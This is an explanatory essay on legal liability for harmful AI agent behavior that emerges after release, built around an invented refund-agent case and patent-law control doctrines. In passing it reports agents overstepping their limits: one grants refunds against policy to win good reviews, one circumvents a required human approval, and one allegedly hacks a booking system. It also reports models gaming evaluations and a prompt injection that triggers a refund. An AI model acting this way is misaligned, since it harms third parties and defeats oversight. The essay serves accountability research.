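# Assigning responsibility for harmful AI behavior that emerges after deployment

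## Who builds, runs and uses an AI agent, and how its behavior can change after release

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, works out the steps and carries them out, for instance by querying a database, sending a message or moving money. A plain chatbot only produces text. Several companies usually contribute to an agent, and some of them keep changing it after release. If an agent that behaved acceptably at release later causes a loss, someone has to decide which of those companies, if any, should pay for it. That question falls mainly to civil liability, the part of the law that shifts losses between private parties. Courts have barely begun to address it. In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic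 AI Accessing Amazon*).

In an invented case, an online marketplace puts a customer-service agent to work in January. The agent can look up orders, but it has to pass refund requests to staff, who refund only within 30 days of delivery. In March a contractor retrains the underlying model on old chats that customers had rated highly. In April the company that built the agent connects it to a payment service so it can pay refunds itself. The agent also keeps notes on past conversations. In June it starts refunding orders well outside the 30 days, and by August it has paid out $400,000. The marketplace has debited this amount from the independent sellers on its site, who want their money back.

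The parties' accounts can all be true at once. The marketplace says that it bought a finished agent and gave it a written refund policy. The company that built the agent can show that the agent followed the policy for months and that the marketplace ordered the retraining. The contractor answers that no chat in its training data broke the policy and that the model it delivered had no means of paying anyone. The payment service carried out valid commands from an authorized account. The developer of the underlying model never saw the chats, the notes or the policy, and the customers only asked for refunds.

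According to Digital Today, an IBM executive described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which summarizes a CNBC report, says the agent did this to get positive reviews.

### From a request to an action

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sorts the parties involved with an AI agent into seven categories: model developers, tooling providers, platform providers, system providers, deployers, end users and third parties. The paper came out of meetings that IMDA, a government body, held in spring 2026 with more than 20 members of the legal community from government, universities, law firms and industry, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each party's contribution is easiest to see by following one complaint through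 the agentic pipeline, the chain of models, instructions, tools, memory and other agents that an AI agent uses to turn a request into actions.

1. A customer, the *user*, writes that a jacket arrived late and asks for a refund.
2. Software from the *system provider*, the company that built the agent and offers it to others, adds text to the message: standing instructions, the refund policy, and any notes from memory that look relevant. The system provider may have put this software together on the service of a *platform provider*, which sells the means to build agents.
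3. The combined text goes to a large language model, which the *developer* trained and released. The model selects a next step, such as looking up the order, and writes it out as a command.
4. The command goes to software from a *tool provider*, here an order database. Tools are usually ordinary code that does the same thing every time it receives the same command.
5. The database returns a delivery date, the model selects another step, and the loop repeats until the model declines the request, hands it to a human or commands the payment service to pay.
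6. Money moves, and a seller who took no part in the conversation, a *third party*, loses the price of a jacket.

The marketplace is the *deployer*, the organization that puts the agent to work for its own purposes. It takes no action in any of the six steps, but it had earlier written the policy and accepted an agent that could pay without a human's approval.

IMDA offers the categories as archetypes, and one company may hold several roles. A developer that sells its own assistant to the public is also a system provider, and so is a deployer that builds its agent in-house. More commonly, the roles are divided among companies. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), companies that offer agents largely take their models from outside developers or derive them from open-source projects. The boundaries between the categories are also unclear.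 The working group considered whether a hypothetical consumer, Alice, was a deployer because she had set the goals and limits of her personal assistant, and decided to leave her as a user.

The contractor in the refund case is a *modifier* because it changed the model itself after release. This kind of party has no category of its own. The annex to the Singapore paper lists fine-tuning as outside a developer's control but does not place it under anyone else's.

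### Three kinds of change after release

Fine-tuning is further training. In the original training, the developer sets the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its output for a given input. To fine-tune the model, a modifier runs it on a new, much smaller set of examples and adjusts the weights until the output looks more like the examples. The side effects can be hard to predict. The contractor may have wanted only a friendlier tone, and every refund in its chats may have been within policy, yet a model trained on them could still learn that conversations go well when the customer gets money.

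Developers also fine-tune models before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for specific tasks. Fine-tuning therefore counts as a post-release change because of when it happens and, usually, who does it. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune them. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers has more control, because others need its cooperation to modify the model and it can cut off their access.

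Tool integration changes what an agent can do without changing its weights. Before April, the marketplace's agent could at worst promise a refund that staff would then refuse, but after April the same output paid the refund. The Singapore group observed that an agent's range of tools usually determines both what it can do and how much harm it does when it malfunctions. Connecting an agent to other agents also counts as tool integration, since each of them gives it new ways to act.

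Continual learning changes an agent through use. If someone regularly retrains the model on its own conversations, the learning changes its weights. More often, the learning is stored as plain text, either as memory notes that the software adds to later requests or as revisions to the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Suppose the marketplace's agent stored a note that customers with late deliveries left five stars after a refund. The note is accurate and looks harmless, but it could bias the agent's next thousand decisions toward refunds. No engineer approves such a change when it happens, and hundreds of customers may each have contributed slightly to it. An investigator can read the note, though, whereas a change in the weights is much harder to interpret.

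In the refund case, all three changes came before the harm, and the developer would not have tested them together. IMDA raises the same difficulty about memory, tools and outside systems.

### Behavior that a change created, and behavior that was already there

A change made after release can *create* a harmful behavior or expose a *latent* one. It created the behavior if the agent as released would not have acted this way in the same situation. The behavior was latent if the released agent would have done the same thing when given the same request, tools and notes, and the later change only put it in that situation.

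Engineers could connect the January model to the payment service and replay the June complaints. If that model also pays late refunds, the tendency was already in the model or in the system provider's instructions, and it showed only once the model could make payments. If it refuses and the fine-tuned model pays, the fine-tuning created the behavior. The result could easily fall in between. If the January model overpays on one complaint in a thousand and the fine-tuned model on one in twenty, the fine-tuning made an existing fault fifty times as common.

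Latent behavior can also surface without anyone changing anything, when an agent meets a new obstacle. One member of the Singapore group described a coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering to release the fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that an Australian user asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. Neither account mentions an earlier change to the agent.

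Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a behavior was absent at release, which weakens a developer's case for blaming whoever modified the model later. Companies downstream can still be at fault if the behavior was already latent in the model. For example, the company that connected a payment service to the agent without testing it on awkward complaints may have been careless.

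### What a claimant has to show

The sellers have a contract with the marketplace. A contract ordinarily binds and protects only the parties to it, so the sellers cannot enforce whatever the marketplace and the system provider promised each other. To sue anyone other than the marketplace, the sellers need tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

The usual tort is *negligence*. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that is not too remote. Under *strict liability*, the claimant need not prove carelessness but typically must prove a defect and that it caused harm. A system provider that tested its agent diligently has a good defense to a negligence claim but may have none to a strict liability claim. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts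 are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligence in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. *Vicarious liability* is liability for someone else's wrong, such as an employer's liability for a wrong committed by an employee.

To prove *causation*, the claimant must generally show that the loss would not have happened without the breach. Many in the Singapore group expected this to be the hard part, because the evidence is scattered across training, system design and prompts, and much of it is proprietary. Some thought it might be impossible to establish what went wrong inside a model. Anat Lior of Drexel University is less worried. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact without examining the software. This inference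 works well when one company is responsible for the whole car. It would help the sellers show that something was wrong with the agent, but would help much less in deciding whether the contractor or the system provider was responsible.

*Foreseeability* limits liability to what a reasonable person would have anticipated. In general, only the type of harm must be foreseeable, not the way it happens. A company that lets software pay refunds can foresee wrong payments, even if it could never have guessed that a note about five-star reviews would cause them. In the Singapore group's hypothetical, Alice's assistant hacks a cloud company to get the details it needs to book her a class. Members thought this escalation was arguably too abnormal to be foreseeable. Others replied that everyone now knows agents act unpredictably, so the unpredictability is itself foreseeable. As the group recognized,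 that reply would make every loss foreseeable unless it is limited to a particular type of harm.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cybersecurity incidents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that this attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choice of what to test. The allegation concerns testing, not a change in behavior after release.

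Attributing an act to someone is a separate step from finding that the act was wrongful. Attributing the June refunds to the marketplace means that, legally, the marketplace paid them. Whether paying them and debiting the sellers was wrongful depends on something else, such as the sellers' contract or a duty of care. The refunds may count as the marketplace's acts and still be permitted under its terms with the sellers. The system provider may also be liable for its own poor testing, even if none of the refunds are attributed to it.

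### Why the agent itself is not a defendant

A claimant can sue only a legal person, which means a human being or an entity, such as a company, that the law treats as a person. An AI agent is neither, and it owns nothing from which to pay damages. *AI agent agency*, a position paper, adds that liability cannot deter a system that does not feel the threat of being held liable.

The word "agent" is misleading here because in law it means someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the law, also requires the agent to consent. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm FKKS expects US courts not to treat an AI system as a legal person and to look instead at whether the human or company that deployed it authorized the conduct. Vicarious liability, which holds a defendant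 responsible for someone else's wrong, raises the same problem because, on the ordinary reading, software cannot commit a tort.

Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and lost, according to CMSWire's *AI in customer service billion dollar mistake when deployed wrong*. CMSWire calls the ruling a legal precedent, but it came from a Canadian small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind courts. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took the same view as the tribunal in September 2026, saying that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

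### Control or role

That leaves the humans and companies, and there are broadly two ways to choose among them. One is to ask who directed or controlled the harmful conduct. In law, a direction-or-control test does this by attributing one party's acts to another party that directed or controlled them. The other way is to ask what role a party holds and which duties the law attaches to that role. The EU's AI Act largely takes this approach, with one set of obligations for "providers" and another for "deployers".

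In practice, people assign responsibility by both role and control. The Singapore paper begins with roles, then looks at what each party could control, and concludes that responsibility should generally follow control, access to information and closeness to end users. The two approaches often give the same answer. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that two years before his remarks on agents, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, which made an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews. Ferguson objected to punishing a developer because other people might use a multipurpose tool to deceive. One can defend both of his positions by arguing either that the business using the tool controls the deception or that it is responsible because it is the deployer.

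In the refund case, assigning responsibility by control could give a different result from assigning it by role. A court looking for control would examine each decision: the marketplace ordered the fine-tuning, the contractor chose the chats, the system provider connected the payment service, and nobody chose the notes. It might find that no single party controlled enough to be responsible for the result. A court looking at roles would hold the marketplace to a deployer's duties, whoever picked the chats, because it was the deployer in January and still was in June. Under this approach, the contractor might escape responsibility altogether, unless the law has a role for someone who changes a model after its release.

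## Tracing a harmful act to a change made after release

Anyone who blames the late refunds on the fine-tuning, the payment service or the notes has to show that the refunds would not have happened without it. The most direct way is an experiment. An investigator preserves the evidence, rebuilds the agent as it was at release, replays the June complaints many times, and then swaps one element at a time to see which swap makes the late refunds stop.

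### Preserving the evidence and rebuilding the agent

When an agent is giving away money, suspending its access to the payment service stops the loss and leaves everything else unchanged. An investigator can then copy the weights, the standing instructions, the tools and their permissions, the notes, and the logs of the conversations that went wrong. Staff naturally want to repair the agent first by tightening its instructions, wiping its notes or retraining the model, but each of these repairs can destroy evidence.

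The logs should include the full text that the software sent to the model at each step, as well as the model's replies. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models could find the step that caused a failure, using complete records of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. The models were right 30.3% of the time with the complete record, compared with about 17% when they saw only the agents' outputs.

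If the January agent used a version of a hosted model that the developer has since retired, nobody else can run that version. A successor model is a poor substitute, because any difference between it and the June agent could come from the developer's own updates. The developer can also change a hosted model without changing its name, so the name in a configuration file doesn't establish which model was running. Open-weight models are easier to rerun, since anyone who kept a copy can do so years later.

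An agent's earlier memory notes are easy to lose because the software may save only the current ones. If an investigator starts in August and replays the June complaints with the August notes loaded, the agent will have two more months of notes about happy customers, and the investigator would probably overestimate how often the agent paid in June. If the conversation logs survive, the investigator may be able to regenerate the June notes by running the earlier conversations through the software in order. But if a language model wrote the notes, it may write them differently the second time.

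A copy that looks perfect can still behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 mid-task states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that determined which calls failed, and restoring it removed every divergence.

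That experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final outcomes matched in every case, so it doesn't show how much such gaps would change an AI agent's decisions. But it does mean that an investigator has to compare the restored agent with the live record rather than rely on restored copies agreeing with each other.

### Why one replay proves little

A language model usually selects its output partly at random, so the same complaint can end in a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. Hosted models vary even at the setting meant to make them predictable, because rounding errors depend on how many requests the server processes together (Shah, 2026, *Causal Agent Replay*). A model that runs alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed can reproduce a run exactly.

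Suppose the June agent pays a late refund in 12% of replays. Ten replays would show no late refund 28% of the time. An investigator who swapped in the January model and saw no late refund in ten replays would therefore have little evidence that the change of model mattered.

An agent that failed can also succeed by luck when its run is replayed. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, where agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock. When they restarted from a random step and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. They therefore compare every attempted fix with a placebo, the same restart without the fix. For the same control, the investigator of the refunds needs to replay the unaltered June agent as often as each altered version.

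How many replays are enough depends on how rare a behavior the investigator wants to rule out. If the true rate of late refunds is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Zero late refunds in 300 runs rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%.

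A developer that points to 300 clean runs of its January model has not shown that the model was free of the fault at release. A model that issued a wrong refund on one complaint in a thousand would still get through 300 runs without an error 74% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs. At that rate, a marketplace with 50,000 complaints a month would issue about 50 wrong refunds a month.

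The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble live use. Replaying one complaint 300 times bounds the rate only for that complaint. To draw conclusions about the agent in general, the investigator needs a broad sample of complaints, including ones that the June agent handled correctly.

### Swapping one element at a time

The investigator puts the January weights into the June agent, changes nothing else, and replays the complaints. The investigator then restores the June weights and swaps in the January instructions, and does the same for the tools and the memory in turn. Shah's software can do most of this. It can change the model from a chosen step onward, edit the history the model reads, replace a tool's output, or force a different action.

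Shah also uses a refund example, in which a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to refund the order in full and the agent obeys. The agent makes this decision one step before it calls the payment service, so the call only carries out the decision, even though it looks like the cause. Shah locates such decisions by resampling each step many times and finding the last step where resampling still changes the outcome.

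Substitution avoids a problem that worried some members of IMDA's working group in Singapore. They pointed out that reviewing a learned component means reviewing its training data, and that nobody can say definitively how many examples a model needs or how varied they must be. An investigator with both sets of weights can measure what the fine-tuning did without answering those questions. But those questions still matter when someone has to judge whether the contractor was careless.

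Testing the effect of a memory takes more care. Deleting the note about five-star reviews also shortens the text that the model reads, which could affect its behavior, so replacing it with a neutral note of the same length gives a better comparison. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend such controls and also suggest keeping the words the same while changing who appears to have written them. In an experiment they cite, moving a wrong claim between the model's own thoughts and a user, tool or memory role changed how often the model openly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points. If the five-star note causes harm only when the software presents it as the agent's own conclusion, the fault may lie more in the system provider's design than in the conversations that produced the note.

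The payment service is hard to test safely because every harmful replay would pay out real money, so investigators have to use a stand-in, as Shah's demonstrations do. But a stand-in may answer instantly where the real service was slow in June, or may look artificial enough for the model to treat the replay as a test. Investigators can check for this by comparing how often the harmful act occurs in the live logs and in the replay. If the live logs show late refunds on 12% of eligible complaints and the unaltered June agent produces them on 2% in the replay, the test is not reproducing the incident, and the results of swaps made in it are weak evidence about the cause.

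### Two changes that cause harm only together

Swapping one element at a time can mislead when changes interact. Suppose the investigator tests both models with and without the payment service, using 300 varied complaints for each combination and the same June notes throughout. These are the invented results:

| Late refunds granted | Staff pay refunds | Agent can pay refunds |
|---|---|---|
| January model | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
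| Fine-tuned model | 0 of 300 | 36 of 300 (12%) |

The count of late refunds has to include every run in which the agent promises one or asks staff to approve one. If the investigator counted only refunds the agent paid directly, the left-hand column would automatically be zero, and the table would not show how the fine-tuned model behaves without the payment service.

Counted that way, the table shows that removing either change cuts the rate of late refunds from 12% to below about 1%, so each change passes the usual legal test for causation. The evidence also supports attributing an individual late refund to the changes. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate with both changes is roughly 9% to 16%. Even if it is 9%, and the rate with either one removed is 1%, only about one late refund in nine would have happened anyway. That comfortably meets the usual standard of proof in US civil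 cases, which is "more likely than not".

The order of testing can hide this. Investigators will find no effect from either change if they add each one separately to the January agent, but will find that each accounts for the whole effect if they remove each one separately from the June agent. Shah describes the same problem for steps within a run and handles it with the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory that averages each contribution over every possible order. Here, fine-tuning adds nothing if it comes first and 12 points if it comes second, so its share is 6 points. The payment service's share is also 6 points. In a synthetic test where two steps caused harm only jointly, Shah's software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the true total of 0.91.

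The formula always gives an even split when neither change has an effect on its own. It does not account for who was careless or who could have tested the combination, and the rules for sharing a loss among several parties may divide that loss differently.

The June notes were present in all four cells of the table, so the 12% might depend on them as well. Testing with and without the notes doubles the table to eight cells and 2,400 runs, and testing both the old and new instructions doubles it again to sixteen cells and 4,800 runs.

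The table also doesn't show which part of the fine-tuning mattered. If engineers fine-tune the January model on an ordinary sample of chats, not just highly rated ones, and it still grants late refunds 12% of the time, then the contractor's selection made no difference, and the behavior resulted from the marketplace's decision to fine-tune the model at all.

### How well software can trace a failure

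Thousands of replays are expensive, so it would help if software could read a log and identify the step worth testing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced this as a research problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and defined the decisive error as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success. Three experts labeled the failures by hand, which took about 84 hours in total. Before discussing their labels, they were unsure of 15% to 30% of them. The researchers then had language models read the logs all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

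Results have since improved a lot. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports accuracy of up to 69.6% for identifying the responsible agent and 46.7% for identifying the step on the same benchmark. The software works backward from the final result through handoffs and repeated details, such as identifiers, so that the model closely reads only the steps that seem to have contributed to that result. Longer runs remain difficult. On a benchmark averaging 156 steps per run, the best exact-step accuracy was 23.6%, and the prediction fell within five steps of the labeled error 36.2% of the time.

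Some of the remaining error may come from the labels. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive mistake, while Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed to. If the marketplace's agent included a separate module that checks refunds against the policy, Zhang and colleagues would blame the model that proposed the late refund, and Chen and colleagues would blame the module that let it through. This is a disagreement about responsibility, and better software would not resolve it.

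One alternative is to build failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failures, each a run that had succeeded until one error was inserted. Canale and Soulis use no labels. In their benchmark, a model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. Their software restores the moment before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 recent models, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. For 5 of the 62 failures, none of the models found a repair.

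A repair can prevent a failure without addressing its cause. For example, making the agent reread the refund policy just before paying might prevent a late refund that the fine-tuning caused. Canale and Soulis accept that the best place to intervene may not be where the failure began.

All of this work looks for a step or component within a single run, but the refund investigation needs to find a change between versions. "The model decided to pay at step 3" would be a correct answer whether the reason was the fine-tuning or a note the agent had saved three weeks earlier in another customer's conversation. I expect automated tracing to be most useful for choosing which runs and steps to replay, and substitution to provide the evidence of cause.

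### What a model's written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. IMDA's paper warns that this text may not accurately represent how the model reached its decision, because the model generates it in the same statistical way as any other output. An investigator who finds a line such as "this customer has waited a long time, so a refund is fair" therefore cannot be sure that this was why the model acted.

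The problem is worse when the suspected cause is fine-tuning. A model ordinarily has no record of its earlier weights, so if retraining made it more generous, its reasoning would probably cite something in the conversation instead, such as the long wait. The reasoning may also mention the five-star note even though the agent would have paid without it. Replaying the complaint with the note replaced tests this. If the refund rate stays at 12%, the note was not needed for the refunds.

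Written reasoning is still useful for deciding what to test first. IMDA's paper suggests that proof may need more reliable methods, such as mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, considers interpretability too immature to serve as proof in court, and would rely mainly on the log of what the user, the agent and its tools did. Substitution tests also depend on good logs, but they can be run without looking inside the model.

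### Who holds the records

In the refund case, different companies hold the records. The developer has the original weights and perhaps its server logs, and the contractor has the training chats. The system provider probably has the instructions and the notes, and the payment service can list every payment. The marketplace has the refund policy and its correspondence with all of them. The sellers, who have to prove the case, have little more than their account statements.

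Tracing a harmful act is harder when agents from different companies are connected. In a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan describes a coordinating agent that chooses specialist agents while it works, so the deployer may not know which ones took part. She proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents, stating which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. A common identity standard would link each agent to its developer. Technical conventions for tracing agents' actions already exist, but Srinivasan argues that a legal duty to use them is missing.

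Yao would require the developer or deployer that controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and system state. If the records were missing or selective, a court could draw an *adverse inference*, meaning it assumes the missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it. Alternatively, the court could require that party to disprove the claim.

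Srinivasan's list is too short to cover changes made after release. A record that names the agent and its developer, but not the version of the weights or the notes loaded at the time, would identify the companies involved, but no one could rebuild the agent from it. Yao's "system state" could cover both the version and the notes if courts read it broadly. An adverse inference can settle a dispute against whoever lost the records even when another party's change caused the harm. That may be justified as a way to encourage companies to keep logs, but it penalizes poor record-keeping without establishing what caused the harm.

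US authorities can also ask a company early on to preserve records. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve records of the Hugging Face attack, which involved a model under test, and warned of sanctions if it did not.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, addresses the imbalance in evidence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and would not help the sellers because it does not cover purely financial losses like theirs. A different invented case is therefore used here, in which an AI assistant for a photo storage service erases a family's pictures. The company that makes the assistant had fine-tuned it and given it a delete function after release.

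Under Article 9, the family must first present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. An activity log showing that the assistant deleted the pictures without a request might be enough. The court must then require the company to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, which could include version histories, test results and saved notes. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also order the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which is important when the evidence consists of model weights and millions of lines of logs. The company can similarly request evidence from the family, such as the instructions they typed, if it shows that it needs this for its defense.

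Under Article 10, the family must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several presumptions make this easier. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect.

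Another presumption deals with technical complexity. If the family still faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link despite disclosure, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. A substitution test could help show that likelihood, and an unavailable model version could help show the difficulty.

Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that never logged its agent's memory has nothing to disclose under that wording, so it may avoid the presumption that applies when a defendant fails to disclose evidence. The family would then have to rely on the other presumptions. Yao's proposal would go further by treating the missing log itself as a reason to infer against the company.

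None of these presumptions identifies the change that caused the deletion. The family may not need to know whether it was the fine-tuning or the delete function, but the company might, because it has the right to rebut every presumption. If the company replays the incident 300 times and the assistant never deletes a picture, that rules out only deletion rates above about 1%. An assistant that wrongly deleted pictures in one session out of 10,000 would pass the same test 97% of the time.

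## The direction-or-control test in patent law

An investigator can show that an agent's late refunds stop when someone removes either the fine-tuning or the payment service, but that doesn't settle whose act the refunds were. American patent courts have worked for years on a similar problem, in which several parties each do part of something and only the whole breaks the law. The courts use a direction-or-control test, which they developed for patents and which may or may not suit harm done by AI agents.

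### A method that nobody performs in full

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention. The invention may be a machine, a substance or a *method*, which is a series of steps such as heating a mixture, filtering it and drying what remains. The patent's *claims* are the numbered sentences that define what the owner can stop. Someone who heats and filters but never dries does not infringe a claim to all three steps. Two companies could therefore divide the steps between them without either one performing the whole method.

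US law recognizes direct and indirect infringement. Direct infringement, under section 271(a) of the Patent Act, carries strict liability, so a company can infringe a patent it has never heard of. Indirect infringement covers those who encourage or help an infringer, and the patent owner has to prove what they knew or intended. It also requires that someone infringed directly, so if no one performed every step of a patented method, the owner may have no claim of either kind.

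BMC Resources owned two patents on paying bills by telephone with a debit card and no PIN. Paymentech, a payment processor, began selling such a service in 2002. The merchant collected the caller's details, Paymentech passed them to a debit network, the network forwarded them to a bank, and the bank approved or declined the charge. In *BMC Resources, Inc. v. Paymentech, L.P.* (2007), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all US patent appeals, held that Paymentech would be responsible for the steps performed by the networks and banks only if it had directed or controlled their actions.

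BMC could not show that. Paymentech had sent the networks a card number, a name and an amount, but BMC had no evidence that Paymentech also told them what to do with the data, or even that it had a contract with the banks. The court cited an earlier case in which a medical device company's representative stood in the operating room and identified instruments for the surgeons. The company was not responsible for the surgeons' acts, because the representative did not direct the surgeons.

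The Federal Circuit recognized that companies might exploit this rule. It would not let a "mastermind" escape liability by hiring a contractor to perform a step, but it accepted that independent companies dealing at arm's length might sometimes share the steps and avoid infringement. If companies were strictly liable whenever their separate acts added up to the method, patent owners would rarely need to prove the knowledge or intent that indirect infringement requires. The court also thought owners could usually protect themselves by writing better claims. BMC had written four parties into a single claim when it could have described what one company sends and receives.

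A year later the court applied the rule to online auctions of municipal bonds. Bidders typed in their bids, and Thomson's system performed most of the other steps. A jury had awarded the patent owner about $38.5 million, which the trial judge doubled to $76.9 million. The judge had told the jury to consider whether the parties knew of each other and interacted, and whether one of them was teaching, instructing or facilitating the other's participation. According to the Federal Circuit's *Muniauction, Inc. v. Thomson Corp* (2008), none of those questions was relevant to direction or control. Thomson controlled access to its system and told bidders how to use it, and that was not enough. (The court also found several of the claims invalid as obvious, so the point about control decided only the rest.)

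The test was now very hard to meet unless the other party was an agent or a contractor. According to a digest of patent cases from the law firm Klarquist, the court in *McKesson* (2011) refused to attribute to doctors a step their patients performed, because the patients had acted voluntarily.

### The rule in Akamai v. Limelight

Akamai sued Limelight in 2006 over a method of delivering web content through a network of servers. In this method, a website's owner tags the items, such as images, that the network should deliver. Limelight performed every step of one patent claim except the tagging, which its customers did. Other claims also included a step in which the customer serves the page itself from its own site. A jury found that Limelight infringed. The trial judge first let the verdict stand, then threw it out after *Muniauction*.

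The case reached the Supreme Court in 2014. The Federal Circuit had by then tried holding Limelight liable for inducing infringement even though no one had infringed directly, and the Supreme Court rejected that. But the justices also noted that the Federal Circuit might have defined direct infringement too narrowly, and sent the case back. On August 13, 2015, ten Federal Circuit judges sitting *en banc*, meaning together rather than in the usual panel of three, unanimously restated the law. Under the Federal Circuit's *Akamai Technologies, Inc. v. Limelight Networks, Inc* (2015), a defendant answers for a step that someone else performed in any of these situations:

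- The other party acts as the defendant's agent, under the ordinary law of agency.
- The defendant contracts with the other party to perform the step.
- The defendant "conditions participation in an activity or receipt of a benefit" on the other party's performing one or more of the patented steps, and also "establishes the manner or timing of that performance".
- The defendant and the other party form a joint enterprise.

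Agency, contract and conditioning are forms of direction or control. A joint enterprise is an alternative to them.

The new part of the rule, conditioning, has two requirements. A company must make something, such as a benefit, conditional on an act, and it must establish the manner or timing of that act. Suppose a cloud storage company gives a discount to customers who encrypt their files but lets them choose their own software and timing. It meets only the first requirement. A competitor that publishes a detailed guide to encryption but charges everyone the same price fails the first requirement, because no benefit depends on encrypting. Neither company would be responsible for its customers' encryption under this part of the rule.

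For a joint enterprise, the patent owner has to prove four elements:

1. an agreement among the members, which may be implied
2. a common purpose
3. a shared financial interest in that purpose
4. an equal right to a say in how the enterprise is run, which gives each member an equal right of control

Each member is then responsible for the steps of all the others. The fourth element rules out most suppliers and customers, because a customer usually has no say in how its supplier operates. It may also rule out many commercial partners. In *Golden Hour* (2010), as Klarquist describes it, two companies formed a strategic partnership, made their programs work together and sold them as a unit, but the court found no infringement. The judges in *Akamai* overruled that decision to the extent that it conflicted with the new rule. Partners like these could now be a joint enterprise, but selling a product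 together does not prove that each had an equal right to direct the other.

Whether one party directed or controlled another, and whether the parties formed a joint enterprise, are questions of fact. A jury normally decides them, and an appeals court then reviews only whether substantial evidence supports the verdict. The Federal Circuit also said that other facts might justify attributing one party's actions to another in future cases.

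### Matching the evidence to the two halves

The jury had heard a good deal about how Limelight dealt with its customers. The court sorted it as follows.

| Evidence | What it showed | Half of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contract that every customer signed | Customers had to identify the content for delivery by Limelight's own process, which meant tagging it | Conditioning |
| Contract term on failures | Limelight did not have to deliver anything if the customer's own server was down, so customers had to serve their pages | Conditioning |
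| Welcome letter | A technical account manager from Limelight would lead the setup | Manner or timing |
| Assigned hostname | Customers had to build a network address chosen by Limelight into their pages, a process that included tagging | Manner or timing |
| Step-by-step instructions and installation guidelines | Limelight told customers how to add the hostname and tag content | Manner or timing |
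| Engineers | Limelight's staff helped with installation, tested the result and stayed available for problems | Manner or timing |

No customer had to buy Limelight's service, and the contract required customers to tag content only if they wanted it delivered. A customer who tagged nothing would get no delivery, but might not have broken any promise. That is probably why the court relied on the fact that Limelight conditioned delivery on tagging, and not on the court's older rule about contracting with someone to perform a step.

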